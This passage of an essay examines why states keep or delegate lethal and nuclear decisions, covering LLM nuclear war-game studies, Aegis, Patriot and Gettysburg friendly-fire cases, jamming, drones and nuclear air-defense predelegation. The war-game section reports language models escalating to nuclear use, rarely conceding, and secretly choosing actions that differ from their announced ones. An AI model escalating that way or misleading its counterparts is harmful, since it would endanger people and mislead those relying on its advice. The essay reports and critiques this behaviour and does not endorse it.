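Long before AI, people used simulations in place of experience with nuclear war. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), Thomas Schelling helped run three-day crisis games for the Pentagon at Camp David between September 1961 and October 1963, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy was the highest-ranking player.

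Computers can easily generate large amounts of simulated experience. If a simulator took an hour to reproduce a year of sensor readings, 1,000 copies could get through 300,000 years in under two weeks. But those years would include only the attacks and malfunctions that engineers thought of. A long clean record would show that the software handles those well, though the failures that matter most may be ones nobody thought to include.

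Researchers have recently used war games to study how language models would behave in a nuclear crisis. In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modeled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each pair played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

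At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic attack. The paper also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) repeats both figures. Both figures may be right, since 20 of 21 games is 95 percent and the breakdown by model is compatible with either. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

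GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model which looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that the norm against nuclear use did little to restrain the models. He thinks such games could become a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers check the results against what they already know about human reasoning. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that he is concerned because models already advise human strategists and will do so more, though he does not suggest that anyone plans to let a chatbot launch missiles.

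Critics have objected to the game's rules, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of an "accident" that moved it one to three steps up the scale, never down. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. Payne himself reports that two of the three all-out wars were accidents that escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

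The same post points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military targets, or anything worse, in at most 11 percent of its moves. This is compatible with the 95 percent figure because each game has many moves. With two players and about 16 turns, an independent 11 percent chance per move would produce at least one such strike in more than 95 percent of games. The figure for whole games is still alarming, since one strike is enough to start a nuclear war, but it does not mean that the models nearly always chose a nuclear strike when they moved.

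Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that war games exist to study human judgment, so a game between language models yields data about language models. They also find the escalation unsurprising, given the models' training data. The literature the models learned from covers threats and resolve far more than backing down, and in official statements governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed.

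### What other simulations found

An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. One of the researchers, Jacquelyn Schneider, later told Politico that it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*).

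Since then the models have become much more capable and the experiments more careful, but the results have not converged. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

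*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from a different design. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and stated that the country's leaders expected to win. Several models launched almost every time, even when their side was already certain to win.

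GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results can be used to compare their designs. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games, it used tactical weapons in about a sixth of the games it played without a deadline and in all of those with one. In Touchent's game, it launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs. Settings such as the amount of reasoning also differed, but the scenario and the rules probably account for most of the gap. The choice of game could therefore make the model look either safe or aggressive.

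Smaller changes to the prompt can also alter a model's choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs when victory was already certain, and in none of the Japanese ones. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one.

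These results are a good reason not to rely on the models' advice in a crisis. A simulation can reveal a fault that disqualifies a system, but showing that a system is safe is much harder, because a real crisis may differ from the simulated ones in ways that matter. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell from their study whether people would have been steadier.

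Another danger of treating these games as a substitute for combat is that an official might conclude from the results that restraint loses wars. Under Payne's rules, the side that acts more aggressively gains territory, and territory decides the winner. GPT-5.2 lost when it held back and mostly won when it escalated, but those results reflect rules that favor escalation.

### People are untested too

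The best objection to this argument is that people have no record in nuclear war either. By a well-known account, Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon in the 1960s, told a general who questioned his expertise that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. An engineer could defend a machine with the same argument.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an intuition deserves trust only if the situation has regular patterns and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who make long-term political forecasts do not, however confident they feel.

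By this standard, a president's instinct about whether an attack is real deserves little trust. Warning officers are better placed because they see many real rocket launches, including satellite launches and missile tests, and can learn what a normal one looks like. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because he knew the system was new, which is knowledge about equipment rather than nuclear war. So people have relevant expertise, but mostly about parts of the problem, some of which software could also learn.

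The human record is also limited evidence of restraint. The nine nuclear powers have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 country-years without a mistaken launch. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above roughly one in 170 years for each country. With nine countries, the record is still just compatible with a mistaken launch somewhere in the world about every two decades. Payne raises the related worry of survivorship bias. Historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear war between great powers, so restraint may look more reliable than it was.

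This affects the comparison with machines, because f in the threshold model counts only the wrongful launches that delegation adds. If people would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years and a machine once in 2,000, delegation would make mistaken launches rarer. The state would not need 300,000 clean years from the machine, but it would still need about 3,000 to show that the machine failed less often than people. Because the human rate is unknown, nobody can say which machines would have a lower one.

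The lack of feedback makes any large change to how this decision is made risky, but it doesn't show that people make the decision better than AI would. A state whose forces would survive a first strike gains little by taking that risk. The same caution applies to changes that don't involve AI, such as giving a president less time to decide or letting more commanders launch without him.

The lack of combat feedback is equally a problem for software that supports the launch decision, where untested automation can enter more easily. The Patriot accidents of 2003 were immediately obvious, but a program that discards false missile tracks might not discard a real one until a war. Until then, its supplier could truthfully advertise ten years without a known failure. Even if each year had been a fair test, that record would be compatible with an average of one failure every three or four years. Officials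 who would demand proof before automating the launch might accept this program because it had no known failures.

### Satellites, cyberattacks and great-power war

If a lack of feedback were enough to make states keep a decision with people, we should see the same restraint in other areas where they have little experience, such as attacks on satellites. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, so they know the weapons can work. But no state has destroyed an enemy's satellite in war, and nobody knows whether striking first would bring victory or only ruin the orbits that everyone uses. No state is publicly known to have let a machine order such an attack. This is only weak support for the explanation, because the decision has hardly ever come up and the relevant plans are secret.

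In the same area, by contrast, SpaceX lets its Starlink satellites steer away from possible collisions without waiting for a person. They do this so often that engineers can check how well it works, and a mistaken maneuver usually wastes only a little fuel. The feedback may have made automation easier to accept, though the minor consequences of mistakes would also explain that.

Cyberattacks count against the explanation. No state has carried out a strategic cyberattack, meaning one that cripples a country's economy or armed forces, so no one knows from experience how one would go. Yet states have released smaller cyberweapons that act on their own. Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges on a network cut off from the internet. Its makers could not count on controlling it remotely, so they programmed it to recognize its target and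 attack. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from computer to computer without anyone choosing each victim. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it also shut down companies around the world and caused damage the White House put at about $10 billion.

Neither weapon had a combat record when its makers released it. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it first on copies of the centrifuges, which gave some evidence that it was reliable, but not of what would happen after its release. So a lack of combat feedback doesn't by itself stop states from delegating. It may do so only when a failure could also be catastrophic.

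War between great powers is a harder case because armies do have feedback, but from other wars. Before 1914, European general staffs could learn from the short wars of 1866 and 1870 and from the trenches and machine guns of the Russo-Japanese War. Most still planned for a quick victory through attack. Today's planners can study Ukraine and Iran, but neither war shows how automated forces would perform when two great powers are jamming, hacking and shooting at each other's satellites at once.

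They have bought the weapons despite that uncertainty. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and cited China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops as the reason. The prospect of losing a battle to Chinese drones was enough to prompt the program, although no American force had lost one.

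## Fast automation in air defense and electronic warfare

Navies and armies were automating air defense decades before Replicator, and they have used the automated systems in combat. They did so because a ship that waits too long for a person to approve a shot may sink. Air defense and electronic warfare therefore show what states do when speed brings a clear advantage. Nuclear-armed air defense, which the United States once had in large numbers, shows whether states still automate when the weapon is nuclear.

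### From detection to firing

An engagement has five steps: detect, track, classify, assign and fire. A radar picks up an echo, and software combines repeated echoes into a track with a position, speed and heading. The software then classifies the object by comparing its track with stored criteria, such as how steeply a certain missile dives. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which friendly aircraft should reply correctly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, or its equipment may be broken. Finally, the system assigns a weapon to the target and fires.

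According to MIT Technology Review, the US Army's Patriot system shows its crew the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The crew never sees the aircraft, so if the software has classified a jet as a missile, they see the icon for a missile. Each interceptor has its own radar and adjusts its course in flight.

The operator does more in some modes than in others. The table covers Patriot and two US Navy systems: Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that is a ship's last defense, and Aegis, which controls a ship's radar and missiles. Paul Scharre describes the Aegis modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). A CNAS history (2017) covers Patriot's two modes and calls Patriot one of the first American tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

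| System | Mode | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual | Fires after the system signals that a target meets its criteria |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Watches and can order it to hold fire |
| Aegis | Manual | Selects each target and orders the engagement |
| Aegis | Semi-Auto and Automatic SM | Lets the system prepare the engagement, then orders it to fire |
| Aegis | Auto-Special | Watches and can stop it from firing |
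| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Approves each engagement |
| Patriot | Automatic | Watches and can stop an engagement |

In the automatic modes, the human is on the loop and the state has delegated the decision to fire. But the crew still decides when to switch the mode on and, with Aegis, which objects it covers. For example, a captain might allow automatic fire only at objects that come from a certain direction, fly low and fast, and don't answer the IFF query.

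### A warship's time budget

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a ship can detect a missile that skims the sea. The distance in kilometers is roughly

d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. A radar 20 meters above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from about 28 km away. At 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At 850 meters per second, it arrives in 32.

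The crew can't spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to form a reliable track, and the ship's interceptors average 900 meters per second and must hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship. If the first interceptor misses, the crew needs another 5 seconds to notice before firing again. These are round numbers, not a real ship's specifications.

| Seconds after detection | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
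|---|---|---|
| Missile hits the ship | 92 | 32 |
| Latest launch, if the ship needs only one shot | 79 | 26 |
| Latest first launch that leaves time for a second | 68 | 9 |
| Time left for people to decide on the first launch | 63 | 4 |

An officer with 63 seconds can look at the track, ask a question and approve the shot, but four seconds is too short to do much. Even slow missiles can overwhelm the officer in large numbers, since assessing eight at ten seconds each would take 80 seconds. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) attributes the automation of air and missile defense to such saturation attacks.

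A navy can gain more time by keeping a radar aircraft overhead. At an altitude of 8,000 meters, the formula gives a detection range of about 380 km, which allows 21 minutes' warning of the slow missile and seven of the fast one. As with launch on warning, the deadline depends partly on what the state has prepared. But the aircraft may be elsewhere, or its radar may fail, and a missile may get past the outer defenses. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* reportedly used its Phalanx on a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 meters per second, the missile would have hit the ship about five seconds later.

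### USS Vincennes

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire at the missiles, and its automatic Phalanx gun was on standby. So when Iran Air Flight 655 took off toward the cruiser *Vincennes* on July 3, 1988, American crews in the Persian Gulf had a recent example of how deadly hesitation could be.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board. When the ship fired, the plane was nine miles away, a little over a minute's flight from the ship.

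The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains how the identification went wrong. An operator picked up a military IFF signal from a plane on the ground at the airport and mistakenly linked it to the airliner. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer coordinating air defense knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds of signal and accepted the military identification. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor overlooked Flight 655. The control room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was late.

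The crew also thought the plane was descending toward them, although it was climbing. The investigation found that they had misread the data from Aegis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The first official account included the same mistake, according to the newspaper's *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles per hour.

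Writers on automation draw opposite lessons from this case. Kania writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much, whereas Kahn and colleagues think the crew rejected a correct identification. The reported findings fit Kahn and colleagues' account better, but not completely. Aegis supplied mostly accurate data, including a real military signal that came from a different plane, and people combined it incorrectly.

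Full automation would not necessarily have saved the airliner. Software would probably not have mistaken the climb for a dive, but it would still have fired if the captain had allowed automatic fire at anything approaching from Bandar Abbas without a friendly code.

The Pentagon blamed the shootdown on stress and kept Aegis in service. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, and no one was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The memorandum approving the findings, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), called for one administrative censure to be withdrawn.

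### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and another shot down an American F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. Both mistakes began with the software, which had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory. Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the invasion, nine destroyed enemy missiles and two (18 percent) destroyed friendly aircraft.

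The UK government published a board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The board thought the criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. *Lessons learned*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, explains that the criteria covered missiles from around the world. The board also noted that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when the plane changed course.

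Sources disagree about how long the crew could have waited. The board says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which includes the missile's flight. The crew could have questioned the icon on their screen in a minute, but perhaps not in ten seconds. Messmer points out that these losses happened with human operators in the loop. The decision by the crew that shot down the Tornado was close to a formality, because they had learned not to doubt the system and had little other information.

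Even a good classifier would have raised many false alarms, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, counted nine Iraqi missiles among 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real missiles, so more than four alarms in five would have been false. The actual record was much better, with one mistaken shot for about every 20,000 flights. But with so few enemy missiles, nearly a fifth of the engagements were still mistaken.

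The board also found that IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in earlier exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other units. Hawley traces the problem back further. Over 25 years, the operators' job had changed from controlling the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills. Tests before the war had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but neither the developers nor the trainers had fully dealt with this flaw.

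An Army briefing soon after the invasion recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding batteries that operated on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. The Army then tried moving the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger command post with more information. But many of the training problems remained, and Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire losses were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested the new software and command post in 2006.

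### The Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

Just before midnight GMT on December 21, 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The planes had been mistaken for Houthi cruise missiles. The first missile hit one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

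The investigation, released a year later, again found both human and technical failures. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, officials describe problems with the ship's IFF equipment, its data link and the Aegis software. The watch team did not know the IFF was not working. Investigators nevertheless called the captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the ship had too few chances to train with the rest of its group, having operated with them for only seven of the previous 45 days.

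A person made this decision, based partly on bad data from machines. The incident also shows how little protection supervisors can offer once the shooting starts. Seck recounts in *Five minutes of chaos* that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the group's watch didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. In the time budget above, a subsonic missile reaches the ship in a third of that time.

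The Navy relieved the captain, started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The IFF fault also affected other ships. Two decades earlier, the Defense Science Board had been puzzled that poor IFF had never been thoroughly fixed. The *Gettysburg* belonged to a different service and used different equipment, but the similarity suggests that combat feedback improves a system only if someone acts on it.

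Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, in what first seemed to be a failure of automated defenses but may not have been one. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the planes down by mistake (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait*). But the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti fighter might have fired on all three (*Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*). The Congressional Research Service still counted them as friendly-fire losses in September, according to Valduga (2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). If the Journal's sources are right, a pilot mistakenly fired on three friendly aircraft in a row with no automatic mode involved.

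### Why the automation stayed

The threshold model helps explain why armed forces responded to these accidents by changing displays, rules and training. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software caused the battery to search for it in the wrong place. That one missile killed more than nine times as many people as the two mistaken Patriot engagements in 2003 combined.

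But automatic operation should be compared with closer human control, not with having no defense. The nine Iraqi missiles came over 30 days and were relatively slow. Crews could probably have examined most of them before firing, so automatic operation may have saved few lives in that campaign. Against 50 missiles in ten minutes, it might save hundreds. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that the largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, and it wanted more human control without giving up the ability to fight fast.

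An automatic mode that a crew can switch off is therefore much easier to accept than a permanent transfer of authority. A captain can turn it on when missiles are incoming and off when airliners are nearby. The captain may choose badly, but a mistake normally destroys one aircraft, and the navy can then investigate and change the rules. It might not get that chance after a mistake with a similar switch for nuclear launch.

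### Jamming and counter-jamming

Decisions can be even faster in electronic warfare, where each side tries to detect and jam the other's radio signals while protecting its own. A jammer can overwhelm a receiver with noise or deceive it. In one common deception, an aircraft records the pulses from an enemy radar and sends back stronger copies, each with a slightly longer delay. The radar follows the copies and places the aircraft farther away than it is, then loses track of it when the aircraft stops transmitting.

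A radar echo from an aircraft 30 km away returns in 0.2 milliseconds. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to press a button when a light comes on, a thousand times longer. If the radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and changes frequency after each one, it could use 200 frequencies before a jammer's operator reacts to the first. People therefore decide in advance what to jam and when, and machines do the jamming.

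Older electronic warfare systems use a library that lists the frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing of known radars, along with a way to jam each one. The system measures an incoming signal, finds the closest match and applies the stored response. This works badly against a signal that isn't in the library. Engineers have to record the new signal, analyze it and send out an update, which can take weeks or months, while an enemy with a modern radar can change its signals in software.

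Learning systems are meant to shorten that delay. Around 2010, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started programs for jammers that would work out a response to unfamiliar signals during a mission. Such a jammer tries a combination of frequency and technique, observes how the enemy's equipment reacts, and uses the reaction to choose the next combination. If it has ten frequencies and ten techniques, it can try all 100 combinations in five seconds at 50 milliseconds each. An operator who spent ten seconds on each would need about 17 minutes. The jammer can still misinterpret a reaction. A radar that goes quiet may have lost the aircraft, or its crew may have passed the target to another radar.

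Armed forces can tolerate many such mistakes because most are reversible. If a jammer blocks a friendly radio, the operator can switch the jammer off and the radio works again. But some mistakes are serious and can't be undone, such as when jamming silences a call for medical help or reveals the jammer's position to a missile. In December 2024 the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight reported losing GPS near Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Russian air defenses then damaged the plane, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. And if a state jammed the satellites that warn a rival of nuclear attack, even for a minute, the rival might think a first strike was coming.

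Electronic warfare fits the competitive argument better than any other case here. Machines are far faster than people, slow responses fail within seconds, and both sides quickly learn what works. But electronic warfare is also routine and usually harmless, so, like cyber defense, it is a weak test of why states delegate.

### Drones that lose their pilot

In Ukraine, jamming has led both sides to automate part of an attack that can kill people. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The radio link is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone flies low, buildings and hills block the signal, and the enemy has placed its jammers. A drone that loses contact 300 meters from the target, flying at 25 meters per second, has to cover the last 12 seconds without a pilot steering it.

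With autonomous final guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen before the link fails. Software then compares successive images and steers the drone to keep the vehicle in view. A person has still decided on that attack, so by the definition used here the state has automated the steering but not delegated the decision. The state would be delegating the decision if the pilot sent the drone to an area and let the software pick a vehicle there. Some weapons have long picked radars as targets in this way. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for radar signals and dives at the source. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) dates the Harpy to the late 1980s.

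Final guidance seems to offer a large benefit. Kateryna Bondar wrote in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, it would cut the number of drones needed for each successful attack from about seven to fewer than two. These figures come from people with a stake in the technology, and they don't show how often the software steered toward the wrong object.

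It is harder to say how widespread the technology is. In 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, so this order, one of the best known, would have equipped fewer than 1 percent of them, though other companies also make such kits. Using public data from 2019 to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet as deployed systems with AI functions. The Lancet can reportedly find targets by itself. They also point out that such a weapon may switch between a mode in which a person authorizes the attack and one in which AI carries it out. Outsiders therefore have difficulty telling from its design or wreckage whether a person or the AI chose a given target.

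The evidence is good that software often steers drones in the last seconds of an attack, but much weaker that either army regularly lets it choose whom to attack. If neither does, the software's limitations may be one reason. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on vehicles in forests can misidentify them in a desert, and soldiers also disguise their vehicles and put out decoys.

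An army under strong competitive pressure can respond to jamming by protecting the link between a drone and its pilot instead of making the drone autonomous. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that unwind a thin fiber-optic cable behind them, often for 10 km or more. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can keep control until impact, although the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

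The pressure to automate small drones comes mainly from the risk of losing contact rather than from the need for speed. A pilot can usually steer quickly enough as long as the signal gets through. The Soviet Perimeter system was also a response to the risk of losing contact, in its case with commanders, but it kept a human crew on the side that would be cut off. A small drone cannot carry a crew.

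### Nuclear weapons for air defense

Conventional air defense differs from nuclear launch in both speed and type of weapon, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters more to states. From the 1950s, however, the United States planned to use nuclear weapons to defend itself against bombers. If the type of weapon mattered most, we would expect presidents to have controlled these weapons as tightly as the missiles aimed at Soviet cities.

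Engineers chose nuclear warheads because early rockets were inaccurate and a single bomber could destroy a city. From 1957, fighters carried the Genie, an unguided rocket with a warhead of about 1.5 kilotons. Its explosion would destroy anything within a few hundred meters, so it did not need to hit a bomber. In July 1957 the Air Force exploded one high above five officers in the Nevada desert to show that people on the ground would be safe. The BOMARC missile, deployed from 1959, could carry a nuclear warhead hundreds of kilometers. A computer network called SAGE processed the radar data and guided the missile by radio until the missile's own radar took over near the target.

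In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved advance instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defense of US territory, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that obtained the documents. He later approved broader instructions that covered other nuclear weapons. The archive's earlier release, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), describes draft guidelines from May 1957 for responding to sea or air attacks on US territory when there was no time for consultation. War plans of the period envisaged using thousands of air defense weapons against Soviet bombers, according to the archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

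The National Security Archive concludes in another summary of the documents that presidents were willing to permit "almost automatic use" of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. "Automatic" here refers to standing orders for people, not to machines. Even for retaliation, a 1959 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* let senior commanders use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly did not permit a decision by the president or his stand-in.

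Bombers were slow enough that presidents would probably have had some time to decide whether to fight, but pilots had very little time for each interception. A fighter and a bomber closing at 500 meters per second would cover the Genie's range of roughly 10 km in 20 seconds. With hundreds of bombers in the air, no president could have approved each shot.

So time pressure and the number of decisions together loosened central control even over nuclear weapons, and the president did not keep every decision about them. This is evidence against explaining launch restraint by the type of weapon alone, although the norm against nuclear use was less settled in the 1950s than it later became.

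The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of speed, because the stakes also differed. A Genie fired by mistake high over Canada might have destroyed an airliner, a loss closer to Flight 655 than to the destruction of a city. Eisenhower may have predelegated these weapons partly because a single mistake would do less damage, and because he would use them over friendly territory against an attacker. Speed and lower stakes together explain his choice better than either alone.

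Predelegation weakened central control, but people largely kept control of the decision to fire, which passed to commanders and pilots rather than to a machine. A fire-control computer on the Genie's launch aircraft calculated when to release the rocket, but a pilot flew the interception and had to arm the weapon. The SAGE computer system guided the BOMARC toward its target after people at the consoles had assigned the missile.

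### Nuclear-armed missile interceptors

Defending against ballistic missiles left even less time. The American Safeguard system, which became fully operational in North Dakota in October 1975 and shut down within months, had two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. The smaller one, Sprint, was held back until enemy warheads entered the atmosphere, where the air would slow lightweight decoys. A warhead falling at 7 km a second covers 105 km in 15 seconds, so computers had to assign and guide the interceptors. As far as the public record shows, people still had to authorize the use of the nuclear weapons before the computers could use them. It is less clear how much officers would have approved after that.

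Moscow has had nuclear-armed interceptors since the 1970s. The current system, the A-135, entered service in the 1990s, and analysts believe its short-range interceptors were designed to carry nuclear warheads. According to Russian accounts, its computers can run an engagement automatically after the crew has put the system into combat mode, and its main radar can keep operating if it loses contact with higher command. Outsiders can't check these claims, and it is not publicly known who must authorize combat mode or whether the warheads are always fitted.

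If the accounts are accurate, this is the closest known case of delegating the use of a nuclear weapon to a machine. A person would authorize the system to fight, but its computers would select what to fire at and when. This resembles Aegis in Auto-Special mode more than Perimeter. It would also be hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Russia's promise of "decisive human involvement", unless switching on the system counts as the decisive step.

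The United States no longer faces this problem because its current interceptors do not carry nuclear warheads. Better sensors and guidance let them destroy a target by hitting it or exploding close to it, so engineers could remove the nuclear warhead and keep the automation needed for a fast defense.

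## The nuclear taboo and attempts to extend the rule of human control

Better guidance and an aversion to nuclear weapons have both helped keep nuclear warheads out of American interceptors. When Pentagon advisers revived the idea of nuclear interceptors in 2002, members of Congress objected and the idea went no further. This aversion, the nuclear taboo, is the last of the four features that might explain launch restraint. If states keep people in charge of launch only because nuclear weapons are taboo, attempts to extend the rule of human control to conventional weapons will probably fail.

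### Two separate norms

The taboo is about whether to use nuclear weapons at all, while the rule of human control is about who decides. A president who orders a nuclear first strike after a week of deliberation breaks the taboo but obeys the rule. A machine that answers a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons breaks the rule, though many people would think the taboo no longer applied once the enemy had fired first. India addressed the two separately in its October 2026 speech at the UN. According to News India Times, it wanted people to decide on nuclear use and also said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a legal agreement.

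The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gave the fullest account of the taboo in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that fear of retaliation can explain why Washington and Moscow never attacked each other, but not why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, when its enemies had none. She looked for the reason in what officials said to one another. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. They evidently didn't share the taboo, but they treated it as a real obstacle. By 1991, in Tannenwald's account, senior officials had largely come to share it.

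The evidence from 1991 also fits a military explanation. Colin Powell, then the highest-ranking American officer, wrote in his memoirs that he asked his staff what nuclear weapons could do to Iraqi troops in the desert. They told him that seriously damaging a single dispersed division would take a considerable number of weapons. Powell says the result unnerved him, and he got rid of the study. His reaction is consistent with a taboo, but the study also gave him a purely military reason not to use the weapons.

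Tannenwald also thinks that by singling out nuclear weapons, the taboo made other ways of killing large numbers of people look more acceptable. A special rule for nuclear launch could similarly make other automation look more acceptable if governments point to the one decision they reserve for humans while delegating many others to AI.

### How strong is the taboo?

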